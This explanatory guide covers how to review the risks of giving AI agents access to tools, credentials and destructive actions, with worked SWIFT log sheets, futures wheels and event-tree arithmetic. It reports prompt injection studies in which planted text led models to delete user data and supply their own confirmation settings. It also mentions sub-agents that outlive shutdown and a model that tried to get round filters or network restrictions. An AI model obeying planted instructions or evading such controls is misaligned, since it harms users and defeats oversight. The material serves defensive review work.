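Destructive tools can run without a user's confirmation partly because server and host developers each leave it to the other to ask. A server for the mapping program QGIS skips its own confirmation because its author expects hosts to ask. Other servers request confirmation, but only through the host. Yao and colleagues found 168 destructive tools that do this by default, and 130 of them can still run if the host cannot pass the request to the user. Of these, 30 proceed without confirmation and 100 accept a confirmation setting that the model can fill in itself.

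Reading one side's code therefore does not show whether a person will see the question. The reviewer has to connect the actual host to a harmless stand-in server, ask the agent to delete a dummy item, decline any prompt that appears, and check the server's log for the call. Yao and colleagues did this with a list of notes held only in memory. The reviewer should repeat the test with nobody at the keyboard, because hosts handle that case differently. Codex CLI, a coding agent, refused the call when no one could approve it, but Crush, another coding agent, approves calls automatically in unattended runs.

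Unlike the previous assumptions, the assumption that an agent will not treat text it reads as instructions cannot be confirmed by any test. In the same study, a tool that only listed notes also returned planted instructions to delete a note the user wanted to keep. Four of the five low-cost models deleted it in a combined 479 of 960 runs, and the fifth never did in 240 runs. When deletion required a confirmation setting, the models supplied it themselves in 127 of 169 attempts, even though the planted text did not mention it. One successful attack disproves the assumption for that agent, but a model that resists every attack in a test may still follow one worded differently. For any agent that reads untrusted input, reviewers should treat this assumption as false and examine what the agent could do next.

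### Undoing a deletion

Whether a deletion can be undone may depend on how someone requested it. Until spring 2026, Railway kept storage volumes for 48 hours after a customer deleted them in its dashboard, but removed them immediately when a program made the same request. Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) announced the 48-hour delay for both kinds of request. Before the change, someone who had tested recovery through the dashboard might have wrongly assumed that they could also recover volumes deleted by an agent.

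Backups help only if whatever destroys the data leaves them intact. In the PocketOS incident, the deletion extended to the backups, which then appeared to be gone. To test this assumption, the reviewer deletes a disposable database through the route and with the credential the agent would use, restores it from backup, and records how long the restore takes. The reviewer then tries to delete the backup with the same credential, because a backup that this credential can delete is not independent.

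Restoring data does not reverse what happened in the meantime. Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, note that effects on outside systems generally cannot be rolled back, so an agent can only compensate with a second action, which may also fail. If an agent withdraws an offer to a supplier, the supplier may already have acted on it. If it refunds a payment without knowing whether the payment went through, it may refund money nobody paid. Trofimov and Novikov also examined the standard labels on 98,291 MCP tools and found them too coarse to specify fully whether and how an effect can be compensated.

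The company with the support agent could restore the old price file in minutes. Customers the billing agent had already charged would need refunds, and those refunds would not cover any overdraft fees.

### Whose rights the agent has

An agent may appear under its own name in a chat window while it works through an employee's account, with all of that employee's rights. A reviewer can check this by having the agent do something harmless and seeing which account appears in the target system's log. The reviewer can then ask the agent to open a file that the employee can open but the task does not require.

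People disagree about whether an agent should inherit its user's rights at all. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) calls this full delegation, in which the agent acts for the user without constraints. It is convenient because nobody has to set up and maintain a second set of permissions. Parkinson and colleagues note that an agent can discover a new subgoal halfway through a task, and with inherited rights it is less likely to stop there for lack of access. Inheritance is also safer in one respect, because an agent limited to its user's rights cannot show the user anything they aren't allowed to see, whereas one shared account with broad rights could become a confused deputy for everyone who uses it.

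Michael Scott, security chief at Immuta, which sells data access control software, takes the opposite view in Help Net Security's *Immuta CISO predicts critical AI incidents at major enterprises within 18 months*. He wants companies to treat agents as less trusted identities that do not inherit all of their users' access, because an agent may finish a task in a way nobody anticipated when granting the permission. *How Security Teams Can Manage Agentic AI Risks*, an opinion piece in Infosecurity Magazine, explains why the problem is new. Companies often copy an existing employee's permissions to a newcomer because it is simpler than working out what the newcomer needs, and this has been manageable because people understand context and fear the consequences of misusing access. It adds that when an agent acts under a person's identity, the records do not show which of them did the work.

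Both pieces offer argument and experience, not measurements, but they identify a weakness in the case for letting agents inherit their users' permissions. An agent has no more permissions than its user, but employers count on people to leave most of their permissions unused, and they can't count on an agent to do the same. This matters most when an agent reads untrusted input. Inheritance adds little risk if an agent only summarises its user's own documents and can't send anything out.

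A separate identity doesn't solve the problem by itself, since a company can give it rights just as broad. Infosecurity Magazine proposes a composite identity, which links the agent to the person instructing it so that the system can check both. If the system allows only actions that both may take, the agent can't exceed its user's rights or its own. But the support agent takes requests from customers, who have no rights in the repository. If it merges code through an engineer's account, it has her rights only because she installed it.

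### Sub-agents and temporary access

An agent may hand part of its task to a sub-agent, and people often assume that the sub-agent then has less authority than its parent. Cai, Zhang and Hei (2026), in *When Child Inherits*, found that real agent frameworks can break this boundary, for example by passing on the parent's memory insecurely. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026), a proposed design for systems of agents, sets conditions that each delegation from a parent p to a child c should meet:

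- Permissions(c) ⊆ Permissions(p)
- Scope(c) ⊆ Scope(p)
- Budget(c) ≤ remaining budget of p
- End time(c) ≤ end time(p)

The symbol ⊆ means "is contained in or equal to", so a sub-agent that receives everything its parent has still meets the conditions, which only prevent authority from growing. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* sets a stricter standard, under which a sub-agent gets only the authority its part of the task requires. A parent with €100 left could also give €100 to each of ten sub-agents, and each delegation would meet the budget condition on its own, so the design also limits their combined budget.

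A reviewer can test delegation by having the parent agent hand over a small, harmless task, then using the sub-agent's credential to attempt something only the parent needs to do. The reviewer can also stop the parent to see whether the sub-agent can still act. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that sub-agents may keep running unseen after someone shuts down the agent that launched them.

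Temporary access often lasts longer than anyone intended. Jordan Mauriello, chief technology officer at the IT company SHI, told IT Brew that people open up permissions to solve a specific problem and then forget to lock them down again (*AI agents with access to your bank account and credit card could cause chaos*). An expiry date helps only if every system enforces it. *The Agent Operating System* notes that withdrawing access may not take effect immediately if the agent is working on a task offline. The reviewer should wait until the expiry time has passed and repeat a request that worked before. They should then look for anything the agent created while it had access, since a token it issued on the last day may have no expiry date.

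*Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) suggests avoiding much of this by computing permissions for each task as it arrives, so that credentials the task doesn't need are never issued and can't be misused.

### Finding assumptions nobody has voiced

The catalogue covers common assumptions, but the most dangerous one may be specific to a single company. RAND's *Assumption-Based Planning* (2002) attributes many unwelcome surprises to assumptions that leaders had not expected to fail or had "forgotten" they were making. One way to find such assumptions is to ask of each safeguard, "What must be true for this to work?"

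Suppose the company requires an engineer to approve each of the support agent's merges. This works only if the agent cannot approve its own merges, the code that goes online is the code the engineer saw, and the engineer notices a changed price among a dozen corrected help pages. The reviewer then asks what each of these conditions depends on. The engineer will notice a changed price only if the approval screen displays the price file, and some screens hide long or automatically generated files. The questions have led from a general rule about approval to a condition that anyone can check by looking at the screen.

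Dewar and colleagues recommend reading plans and interviewing the people who wrote them to find places where a plan relies on something but does not cover what to do if it fails. For example, a company may have a detailed procedure for restoring its database from backups but none for losing them, which suggests that it assumes this cannot happen. Dewar also recommends giving the finished list of assumptions to an outsider and explaining that it contains only the load-bearing ones its writers could think of, so that the outsider feels free to add something the others found too obvious to mention. He admits that it is hard to measure how many surprises the method has prevented, but says that a typical application turns up at least one or two unstated assumptions that matter.

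Reviewers can find other mistaken assumptions by comparing documentation with observed behaviour. Shi and colleagues report on a financial exchange tool that, according to its description, required the user to approve every order, but its code submitted orders directly. Anyone who read only the description would have recorded a safeguard that did not exist. *SkillScope* (2026) tested skills, which are packages of instructions and code that people add to agents, and confirmed actions beyond what the user's request required in 7,033 of 16,743 tasks. Most of this behaviour came from the written instructions, so a reviewer who inspects only a skill's code will miss much of it.

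### The assumption register

An assumption register is a table of the assumptions behind a grant. It records the evidence for each one, who is responsible for it, when someone last checked it, and what breaks if it is false. Three rows for the support agent might look like this:

| Statement | Evidence | Owner | Date checked | What breaks if false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The deployment job's token cannot delete the database or its backups | Disproved: the token's scope includes deleting both | Head of cloud systems | 5 October | Anyone who gets code merged can destroy the data and the means of restoring it |
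| A customer's ticket cannot make the agent merge a change | None; no test can confirm it, so treat as false | Head of support software | 5 October | Strangers can change the website and the price file |
| The billing agent charges only prices that a person has approved | An engineer remembers such a check; nobody has found it in the code | Head of billing | Never | One wrong merge overcharges or undercharges every customer |

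Each assumption is stated specifically enough that a single observation could disprove it, which would not be true of "The token is secure." The owner of an assumption should be someone who can change what it describes, so the person who runs the cloud systems owns the assumption about the token, even though the support team wants the new permission.

The rows also need to be read together. If only the second assumption were false and customers could change only help pages, the result would be embarrassing but repairable. If the first assumption were also false, a stranger's ticket could lead to the loss of the company's data. The company shouldn't grant the merge permission until it has replaced the token and found out about the price check.

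The date of a check matters because the evidence gets old. *MCP-38* notes that the protocol has no built-in way to verify that a tool is unchanged since someone approved it. It recommends storing a hash of the approved definition, a short fingerprint that would no longer match if anyone altered the definition. A changed hash is a good signpost because it is unambiguous and a program can watch for it. But the hash stays the same if the operator changes only the code behind the definition, so the owner still has to repeat the test from time to time.

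## Running the what-if questions step by step

The access map shows where an agent's actions could lead, and the assumption register lists the beliefs that make a grant look safe. Someone still has to work out what could happen along each path. In industry, a small group usually does this in a set order, because one person is likely to think mainly of failures they have already seen.

### A SWIFT session

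In its ASEMS Online guidance on SWIFT, the structured what-if technique, the UK Ministry of Defence recommends a team of four to eight people, including a leader and a recorder. At least one member should have technical knowledge of the system, and one or two should have experience operating it. For the support agent, the team might include a leader, a recorder, the engineer who maintains the deployment job, the person who issues cloud credentials, someone from billing, and an employee who answers tickets every day.

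The leader prepares a checklist of possible problems from accident reports, standards, legislation and an analysis of the task. The ministry advises the leader in one passage to circulate the checklist before the first session, but in another to withhold it from the experts and use it only to prompt them. Withholding it is better for a review of an agent's access. The ministry warns that a team may rely on the checklist as a "cheat sheet" and lose its creativity, and no general checklist will include what is peculiar to one company's tokens and jobs. The team should still get the access map in advance, because its members can correct it.

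The session begins with a review of the proposed change, including why the company wants it, what effects the company expects, which procedures would have to change, and how long the change will last. The leader then announces a category of questions, such as operating errors, and the team asks as many as it can. Questions can begin with "What if", "How could" or "Is it possible". The recorder writes them down, but nobody answers them yet, because discussing one question can make people forget the next. The leader consults the checklist only after the team runs out of ideas.

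*When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment* (Govers, Šćepanović and Quercia, 2026) mentions two known problems with free-form group brainstorming: people have to wait while others speak, and they hold back ideas for fear of being judged. A leader can reduce both by giving everyone a few minutes to write questions silently before anyone reads one out.

Next, the recorder reads out each question, and the team works out how the system and neighbouring systems would respond. If the team considers the existing safeguards sufficient, it moves on. Otherwise it writes a recommendation, which should state the deficiency and the objective without prescribing a particular fix. The leader may take the most serious questions first, since a recommendation for one of them often covers several others, but the team must still consider every question. At the end, the leader asks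 whether "anything else" has come to mind.

The ministry's sample log sheet covers transferring fuel from a tanker to another ship. One question is what happens if the operator connects the hose to the wrong tank. The sheet lists a possible overfill as the consequence, the operator's training as the safeguard, and an independent check of the tank before the transfer starts as the recommendation. The row does not cover where the excess fuel would go.

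In HAZOP, the team applies a fixed set of guide words, such as "no", "more" and "reverse", to each part of a system in turn. ASEMS Online's *HAZOP* includes a log sheet for the same fuel transfer as the SWIFT sheet. Under "no flow", the HAZOP sheet lists a closed valve before the pump, a closed valve after it, and a blocked line or filter, none of which is on the SWIFT sheet. Only the SWIFT sheet lists a heavy sea, the wrong tank and an emergency manoeuvre. Both include a burst hose. These are short teaching examples and not a test of the methods, but they illustrate how guide words draw attention to the equipment and open questions to its surroundings. HAZOP also takes more time and concentrates on single failures, whereas many of an agent's worst chains require several things to go wrong. The ministry suggests HAZOP for sections where the consequences could be severe. The company could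 use it on the deployment job alone, asking what happens if the job doesn't deploy, deploys repeatedly or brings back an older version.

Card, Ward and Clarkson (2012), in *Beyond FMEA*, proposed SWIFT to hospitals as a more efficient alternative to failure mode and effects analysis, which goes through the ways each element of a system can fail. But SWIFT depends entirely on what the team knows. The ministry adds that a finished analysis is hard to check for oversights because it has no formal structure to check against. For an agent, the access map can provide that structure, since every node the agent can reach should appear in at least one row of the log sheet.

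### Asking again about each answer

An ordinary SWIFT sheet has no column for what a consequence leads to. The ecologist Garrett Hardin considered this the most important thing to ask about any intervention. In *An Ecolate View of the Human Predicament*, a talk he later developed into his book *Filters Against Folly* (1985), he argues that "we can never do merely one thing" and that we must ask "And then what?" of every well-meant proposal. His example is the Aswan High Dam, which gave Egypt the extra water and electricity its engineers wanted. The dam also held back silt that had fertilised farms along the Nile and fed sardines in the Mediterranean, and by Hardin's account the sardine population fell by 97%. Year-round irrigation also favoured the snails that carry schistosomiasis.

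The futures wheel turns Hardin's question into a routine. Once the group has filled the first ring, Glenn says the leader should ask them to forget the original item in the middle and name the most likely impacts of each answer in that ring. These impacts form the second ring, and repeating the step produces the third.

Forgetting the original item is useful in an access review. Reviewers who still have "correcting help pages" in mind may judge the deployment job by that harmless purpose. If they look only at the job, they will ask what a program with the job's token could do. They need to return to the original item when judging whether the whole chain is possible, because a safeguard near the beginning may stop everything after it.

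Bengston (2016), in a paper also called *The Futures Wheel*, advises groups to complete each ring before starting the next. He writes that following one consequence directly to its third order encourages linear thinking and produces poorer insights. He also asks the facilitator to make sure that each first-order consequence follows from the change with no other event in between. "The company loses its data" would therefore be wrong in the first ring of the support agent's wheel. The group would have to put the deployment job there first, and a safeguard could go at the steps that had been skipped.

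A complete wheel grows quickly. Bengston expects about five consequences for each item, which makes 5 + 25 + 125 = 155 over three rings. In one exercise about ageing forests in the northern United States, the rings had 5, 26 and 122. To limit the work, participants using the European Commission's *Futures Wheel* worksheet sort first-order impacts into social, technological, economic, environmental and political ones, then pursue the two most interesting of each kind. Choosing links by interest would be a bad method for an access review, because reviewers could skip "the deployment job runs", which is one of the least interesting consequences of a merge but the one that leads to the backups.

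The futurist Peter Wagschal's "rule of unanimity" also needs changing. It allows a consequence onto the wheel only if everyone finds it plausible. Glenn presents the rule as one option for keeping a group from drifting into speculation. But in an access review, perhaps only one person knows what the token can do, and the others could keep a real consequence off the wheel. The team should record any consequence for which one member can describe a mechanism, and settle disagreements by checking the system.

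What a group reads beforehand can affect how far it sees. Zhou, Bogucka and Quercia (2026), in *Small-world Networks of Agents Brainstorm AI Risks*, asked 40 people, mostly young and from non-Western backgrounds, to make futures wheels about a companion chatbot. They worked in 11 teams. Five teams started from a list of risks that AI practitioners had thought of, and six from an equally long list produced by language models playing the parts of people with a stake in the chatbot, such as parents and pharmacists. The average team found the following numbers of risks:

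| Starting list | First ring | Second ring | Third ring | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From practitioners | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 | 15.6 |
| From simulated stakeholders | 5.2 | 8.7 | 7.2 | 21.1 |

Teams found about the same number of immediate consequences whichever list they used, but the number of later consequences differed greatly. The practitioners' list led to slightly more privacy and security risks, 1.5 per team against 1.0. The comparison covered only eleven teams and looked at the number and type of risks, not their likelihood. Every team had a list, so the comparison does not settle whether a SWIFT leader should withhold the checklist. It does suggest that a checklist drawn up only by engineers may limit the later consequences a team finds.

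### The combined procedure

The combined procedure repeats its questioning, as in the futures wheel, and records safeguards, as in SWIFT. The assumption register is a second source of questions, because every safeguard depends on an assumption that may be false.

1. Write down the proposed grant in one sentence, with its purpose and duration. This is the first item to examine.
2. For each item in the current ring, ask what it lets the agent reach, what it lets the agent change, and what it enables others to do. Collect the questions by category before answering any of them.
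3. Answer each question on the log sheet. Record the consequence and the number of the row that led to it.
4. Record the safeguards that would stop or limit the consequence, and the assumption each one rests on. Copy any new assumption into the register.
5. For each assumption, ask what follows if it is false, and enter the answer as a new row.
6. Collect all the new consequences into the next ring. If one is already on the sheet, refer to the existing row instead of repeating it.
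7. Return to step 2 with the new ring, and continue until nothing new appears or the team reaches the stopping point it agreed on beforehand.
8. Write a recommendation for each row where the safeguards are insufficient or unproven.

This resembles the breadth-first search of the access map, but the items are events instead of nodes. The map search must end because a map has a limited number of nodes, but people can keep imagining events indefinitely, so step 7 needs an agreed stopping point.

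Steps 2 and 5 produce different kinds of question. The first kind, "What does this consequence lead to?", adds a causal link, so the order of the consequence rises by one. The second kind, "What if this assumption is false?", removes a safeguard from a chain already on the sheet, and the order may stay the same. A team that asks only the first kind can describe a long chain and still believe that a backup or an approval will stop it. A team that asks only the second kind may test the safeguards at the first link thoroughly and never reach the next link.

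The usual SWIFT practice of moving on once the safeguards seem sufficient also has to change, because a safeguard that fully deals with one consequence may do nothing about the next. For instance, if the support agent merges faulty code, an engineer can restore the previous version of the website in minutes, but that doesn't undo anything the code did while it was running.

Recording assumptions matters more for AI than for a fuel pump. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) note in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that practitioners in established industries know the limits of their controls from long experience, but that very little such evidence exists for controls on advanced AI systems. A team that writes "the model will refuse" in the safeguards column therefore can't be as confident in that entry as an engineer is in a pressure rating.

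The same article describes SWIFT and HAZOP as candidate techniques for advanced AI, but warns that such systems can strain methods designed for bounded, deterministic ones. An access review avoids part of this difficulty because the team only has to work out what a language model's tools and credentials would allow if it did something unwelcome, rather than predict everything it might do. Ziosi and colleagues also observe that many AI companies' safety frameworks concentrate on a model's capabilities and tendencies, and cover less systematically its deployment and what it can affect there, both of which an access map shows.

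Teams may want to use a language model to suggest questions. Govers and colleagues tested AI assistance in ten workshops with 54 people. The assistance improved assessments of a companion chatbot but made little difference to assessments of a specialised system for allocating donor kidneys. They recommend that AI offer hints rather than answers early on, and only when a team is stuck, and that it help more later, when the team is sorting and refining ideas. Reviewing an agent's access to a company's systems is probably closer to the kidney case, since most of the relevant facts are known only to the people who run those systems.

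### Question categories for agents

SWIFT's categories came from chemical plants, and the Ministry of Defence adapted them to ships. They include operating errors, measurement errors, loss of integrity, utility failures and emergency operations. An agent has no hull to spring a leak, but several of the categories have close equivalents. These eight cover the common ways in which a permission leads to harm:

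- **Mistaken action:** What if the agent misunderstands the task, changes the wrong item, or repeats a step that should happen once?
- **Misleading input:** What if something the agent reads is false, out of date or written to manipulate it?
- **Found credential:** What if the agent, or a program it starts, comes across a password or token that nobody meant it to use?
- **Wrong environment:** What if the agent takes the production system for a test copy?
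- **Lost recovery:** What if the same action also destroys the means of undoing it?
- **Other agents:** What if another agent reads the result and acts on it?
- **People who rely on the output:** What if someone makes a decision based on the result without checking it?
- **Emergency shutdown:** What if someone has to stop the agent halfway through a task?

The categories serve the same purpose as Glenn's second version of the futures wheel, in which the group must consider impacts in several areas chosen beforehand. Glenn had noticed that groups tend to stay within their own field. Economists, for example, mostly list economic consequences. Similarly, software engineers reviewing an agent may ask many questions about credentials and none about the accountant who uses the agent's figures.

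Outside the process industry, the ministry has the team order the categories by the system's hazards. The support agent's team might begin with "misleading input", because strangers write the tickets. A team reviewing an agent that only tidies up old test servers could start with "wrong environment".

A team can find the people who rely on an agent's output by borrowing a technique from Zhou and colleagues, who asked each of their simulated stakeholders who else the system affects or who else influences it. They then asked the people named the same question, until no new ones appeared or they reached a set limit. For the support agent, this could lead from customers to their banks, which would have to handle disputed payments.

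The leader can use lists of known attacks to build the checklist. OWASP (2025), which publishes software security guidance, listed ten risks for agents and linked several to real incidents. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* gives short definitions. "Agent goal hijack", in which malicious content alters an agent's objectives, belongs under the "misleading input" question. "Identity and privilege abuse" includes agents that reuse or leak inherited credentials, so it overlaps with the "found credential" question. "Memory and context poisoning" is worth adding as a separate question, because false information stored today may mislead the agent months later.

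OWASP's categories mostly describe how things go wrong, while several of the eight above concern what happens afterwards, such as whether the company can recover its data or stop the agent. None of the first eight risks on OWASP's list is specifically about lost backups or a failed shutdown, so a team that used only that list could trace an attack correctly and still underestimate the damage.

### A log sheet for the support agent

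Suppose the team reviews the proposal to let the support agent merge code. Each row below lists the category of its question and the row that led to it. "Grant" means the question comes directly from the new permission. The recommendations state objectives, as the ministry advises.

| Row | From | What if | Consequence | Order | Safeguard and its assumption | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
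| 1 | Grant | *Misleading input:* a ticket gets the agent to merge a stranger's code? | The deployment job runs the code | 1 | Engineers can restore the old website; assumes the code affects nothing else | No code from a ticket goes live without a person's approval |
| 2 | 1 | *Found credential:* the code uses the job's cloud token? | A stranger's code has all the token's authority | 2 | The token is for deployment; assumes it can do nothing else, which is false | The job can deploy the site but cannot delete data |
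| 3 | 2 | *Found credential:* the code deletes the production database? | The business stops | 3 | Backups; assumes the token cannot delete them | Nothing merged into the website can delete the database |
| 4 | 3 | *Lost recovery:* the token can delete the backups too? | The data is gone for good | 3 | None | One copy is beyond the reach of every deployment credential, and staff have tested restoring it |
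| 5 | 2 | *Emergency shutdown:* someone stops the agent while the job is running? | The job carries on and completes the deletion | 3 | The agent's off switch; assumes that stopping the agent stops what it started | Staff can stop the job and cancel its token as fast as they can stop the agent |
| 6 | Grant | *Mistaken action:* the agent enters one customer's discount as the general price? | The billing agent reads a wrong price | 1 | None | The agent cannot change prices |
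| 7 | 6 | *Other agents:* the billing agent charges whatever price it reads? | All customers pay the wrong amount | 2 | A check for approved prices; assumes it exists, but nobody has found it | Someone demonstrates that the check rejects an unapproved price |
| 8 | 7 | *People who rely on the output:* accounts staff trust the billing totals? | The loss goes unnoticed for weeks | 3 | Monthly comparison with expected income; assumes the expected figures use another price source | The comparison uses a separate price list |
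| 9 | 7 | *Misleading input:* the company corrects the price and customers complain about the increase? | The agent takes the complaints for error reports and enters the discount again | 3 | None | The agent does not treat tickets as evidence of the correct price |
| 10 | Grant | *Wrong environment:* a trial merge goes to the live repository? | The deployment job publishes test pages | 1 | A separate test repository; assumes the trial credential fails on the live one | Someone tries the credential on the live repository and records the result |

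The team completed the first-order rows, 1, 6 and 10, before it asked about any of their consequences. The rows are numbered in a different order to keep each chain together, which makes it easier to read.

Rows 1 to 4 lead to the loss of the backups. On an ordinary SWIFT sheet, the team might have stopped after row 1, since restoring the old website is a good answer to bad code on the website. Writing down the assumption behind that answer, that the code affects nothing else, prompts the question about the token. The team reached row 4 in the same way. Only their belief about what would survive changed between rows 3 and 4, and the order stayed the same because deleting the backups takes no further causal link once the code has the token's authority.

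Row 5 shows why emergency shutdown needs its own category. The off switch stops the agent as designed, but it doesn't stop the deployment job, which is a separate program with its own token. A company could test the switch every month without discovering this unless a deployment job was running during the test.

The weakest point in rows 6 to 8 is the check in row 7. Until someone confirms that it exists, the team has two incompatible answers: the billing agent rejects the price, or it charges everyone. Glenn regards such contradictions as a possible strength of the futures wheel because they can reveal the issue everything else depends on. Until someone has demonstrated the check, the team should assume it doesn't exist and keep following the chain.

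Row 9 leads back to row 6 because the agent enters the discount a second time. Glenn notes that a wheel can reveal such feedback loops, and gives the example of highways that bring more drivers and congestion, which lead to more highways. The team does not need to trace the loop again, but it should note that undoing the error could restart it. Someone would have to suspend the agent's merges before correcting the price, then keep them suspended while the complaints come in.

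Several of the recommendations overlap. Limiting the agent to changing the text of help pages would make rows 1 and 6 much harder to reach, provided those pages can't contain code and don't supply prices. Row 2 would still need attention, because an engineer could also merge malicious code by accident, and the token would be just as powerful. Turning such recommendations into precise limits is a separate task, for which Doshi and colleagues use another hazard method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA).

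Before closing the session, the team compares the log sheet with the access map. All eight nodes that the merge permission made reachable, from the repository to the customer charges, appear in at least one row. The public website's visitors, whom the reviewer added to the map to find leaks, do not appear in any row, so the team adds row 11 for a help page that shows a customer's details.

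## How far to follow a chain and which chains to treat first

Asking "what if" of every answer soon produces more questions than a team can discuss. If each question has five answers, the first three orders contain 155 consequences and the fourth adds 625. At five minutes per consequence, a team would need about 13 hours to discuss the first three orders and 65 hours to discuss all four.

The arithmetic overstates the work because it counts every answer as new. The support agent's log sheet has only 11 rows, partly because different questions kept leading to the same few systems. A larger company would still need rules for when to end a chain and which chains to treat first.

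### Why a fixed depth is a poor stopping rule

The simplest rule is to stop after a fixed number of links, such as three, but what that rule finds depends on how someone drew the map. In the example, the production database is four links from the support agent, by way of the repository, the deployment job and the cloud token. If a reviewer draws the job and its token as one node, the database is three links away, though the system is the same. A team that stops after three links would miss the database on the first map, even though that map is more detailed, and find it on the second.

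Counting orders of consequence has the same weakness, and one consequence can belong to several orders at once. Glenn reproduces a futures wheel for the US National Security Agency that shows the need for more software funding as a primary consequence of one development, a secondary consequence of another and a tertiary consequence of a third.

If a team stops at a ring only because the meeting is over, it should list the remaining questions as unexamined, so that nobody later assumes the missing rows mean there is no danger.

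### When a chain can end

It makes more sense to end a chain when it reaches one of the following:

- a loss that the company has already decided it cannot accept
- a safeguard that someone has tested and that blocks the next link
- a state that the team has already analysed
- a link for which nobody can give a mechanism

Once a chain reaches an unacceptable loss, the team has enough reason to change the agent's access. It should still ask whether the company could undo the loss, because the answer affects how urgent the change is.

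A safeguard ends a chain only if it prevents the next link, which restoring the old version of the website does not do.

A state includes both the affected systems and the safeguards that are still working. If a chain returns to the deployment job after the backups are gone, it has reached a new state, in which a mistake that was repairable before may now be permanent.

A mechanism is an account of who or what would act, on which system, and with which credential if one is needed. Glenn points out that a group may believe it understands causes when it has found only correlations, and asking for a mechanism guards against this. If nobody can name one, the team should write down who might know, since the right expert may not be in the room.

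These rules also answer the objection that the questioning has no end. A fixed map with a fixed list of safeguards has a finite number of states, so a team that never analyses the same state twice must eventually finish. An agent that can create accounts or credentials is an exception because it can enlarge the map. The team can treat that ability as unacceptable in itself and end the chain there.

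A slow review also delays useful work. Anthropic's *Zero risk isn't the job*, a guide for heads of security, warns that refusing requests for agents leads employees to connect them in secret, with no monitoring and usually no off switch. It recommends limiting risk to a level the company can manage instead of trying to eliminate it. Anthropic sells agents, so it benefits when companies approve them, but the warning is plausible. A what-if review can end in narrower access instead of a refusal.

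Most of what agents do may not need a long review. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used the company's own model, Claude, to classify 998,481 tool calls, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. However, Claude classified each call in isolation, so the study could not show what a sequence of calls added up to. Merging a corrected help page would probably count as reversible, although the same permission can lead to the loss of the backups. A company can therefore skip reviewing a permission that has no further consequences on the map, but it shouldn't skip one just because each call looks harmless.

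### Loops between agents

Some chains return to where they began, such as when complaints about a corrected price lead the support agent to enter the wrong price again. The harm depends on how many times the loop repeats.

Suppose each error causes r further errors on average. The expected total from one initial error is 1 + r + r² + …, which equals 1/(1 − r) if r is less than 1. This gives 2 errors when r is 0.5 and 10 when r is 0.9. If r is 1 or more, the sum has no limit, and something outside the chain has to stop the errors.

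A loop between two agents can run without anyone noticing. Suppose the company lets the billing agent open a ticket whenever the day's income differs from the forecast. The support agent reads the ticket and changes a price, the billing agent charges the new price, and income differs from the forecast again. The team should record how long each round takes and where a person could interrupt the loop. Staff have time to notice a loop that repeats every month, but one that repeats every minute can run hundreds of times overnight.

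Schneier on Security's *Agentic AI Could Improve Everything or Cascade into Doom* imagines agents triggering one another on a much larger scale in July 2028. After a bug at a major internet provider, companies' agents automatically rent servers from other cloud firms. Agents at those firms mistake the requests for an attack and lock customers out. Some companies switch to their own servers, electricity demand jumps, and power utilities' agents respond with blackouts. The article says that the scenario is fictional and that experts could dispute the details.

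### The probability of a chain

The probability of a chain is the product of the probability of each link given that the earlier links have happened. For four links:

P(chain) = P(L₁) × P(L₂ | L₁) × P(L₃ | L₁, L₂) × P(L₄ | L₁, L₂, L₃)

The vertical bar means "given". If each of these probabilities is 0.8, the chain has a probability of about 0.41, so it is less likely than not even though every link is likely.

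An event tree applies this calculation to all the possible outcomes of one initial event. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Event Tree Analysis*, the nuclear and chemical industries have used such trees widely. The analyst asks a series of questions, usually yes-or-no, about what happens next. The analyst gives each answer a probability that depends on the earlier answers, then multiplies the probabilities along each path. The probabilities of all the outcomes must add up to 1, so the analyst can check the work by adding them.

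Suppose the support agent tries to merge a stranger's destructive code. An engineer reviews the change, an automatic scan checks it, and an alarm cancels the cloud token if anything tries to use it for a deletion. If each of these invented safeguards stops 90% of the attempts that reach it, the outcomes are:

| Outcome | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| The engineer rejects the code | 0.9 | 0.9 |
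| The scan stops it | 0.1 × 0.9 | 0.09 |
| The alarm cancels the token in time | 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9 | 0.009 |
| The code deletes the data and the backups | 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 | 0.001 |

The figure of 0.001 is correct only if each safeguard is just as reliable after the others have failed. *Event Tree Analysis (ETA)* states that multiplying separate failure rates is valid only if the safeguards are independent, and that the conditional probabilities needed otherwise are not always easy to specify. The UK Ministry of Defence lists assumed independence among the method's weaknesses, because it can hide a common cause that makes several safeguards fail together.

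Code disguised well enough to fool the engineer may also get past the scan. If the scan misses half of what the engineer missed, the probability of losing everything rises to 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.005. If the cloud token can also switch off the alarm, code that has the token can do so before deleting anything, and the probability becomes 0.1 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.05, or 50 times the original estimate. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) suggests modelling such dependencies with Bayesian networks, diagrams of how the probability of one event depends on others. For a few chains, it may be enough to write down which credential could disable each safeguard and look for repeats.

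Independence also fails when an agent searches for a path that works. Unlike a broken valve, an agent that meets an obstacle may try a different tool. If three independent routes each have a 0.2 chance of working, an agent that tries all three succeeds with probability 1 − 0.8³, or about 0.49.

*Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (Owiredu-Ashley, 2026) describes a test of an office agent against planted instructions meant to misdirect it. A filter that removed the agent's email tool, among others, reduced the measured success rate of the attacks from 40% to zero. But in one run that the benchmark had counted as a successful defence, the agent still reached the attacker's outside address through a tool the filter had left in place. Agents may also look for another route when nobody is attacking. Anthropic's safety assessment of Claude Opus 5 reports that in less than 0.01% of monitored outputs, the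 model tried to get round filters or network restrictions to achieve a user's goal. A team should therefore estimate the chance that at least one route to a loss works, as well as the chance for the route it thought of first.

### Repeated runs

A chain that is unlikely in any one run becomes likely over enough runs. If each run independently has a probability p of completing the chain, the probability of completing it at least once in n runs is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. A probability of 0.001 per run becomes about 0.63 over 1,000 runs. A support agent that handles 50 tickets a day, with one run per ticket, would reach 1,000 runs in 20 days.

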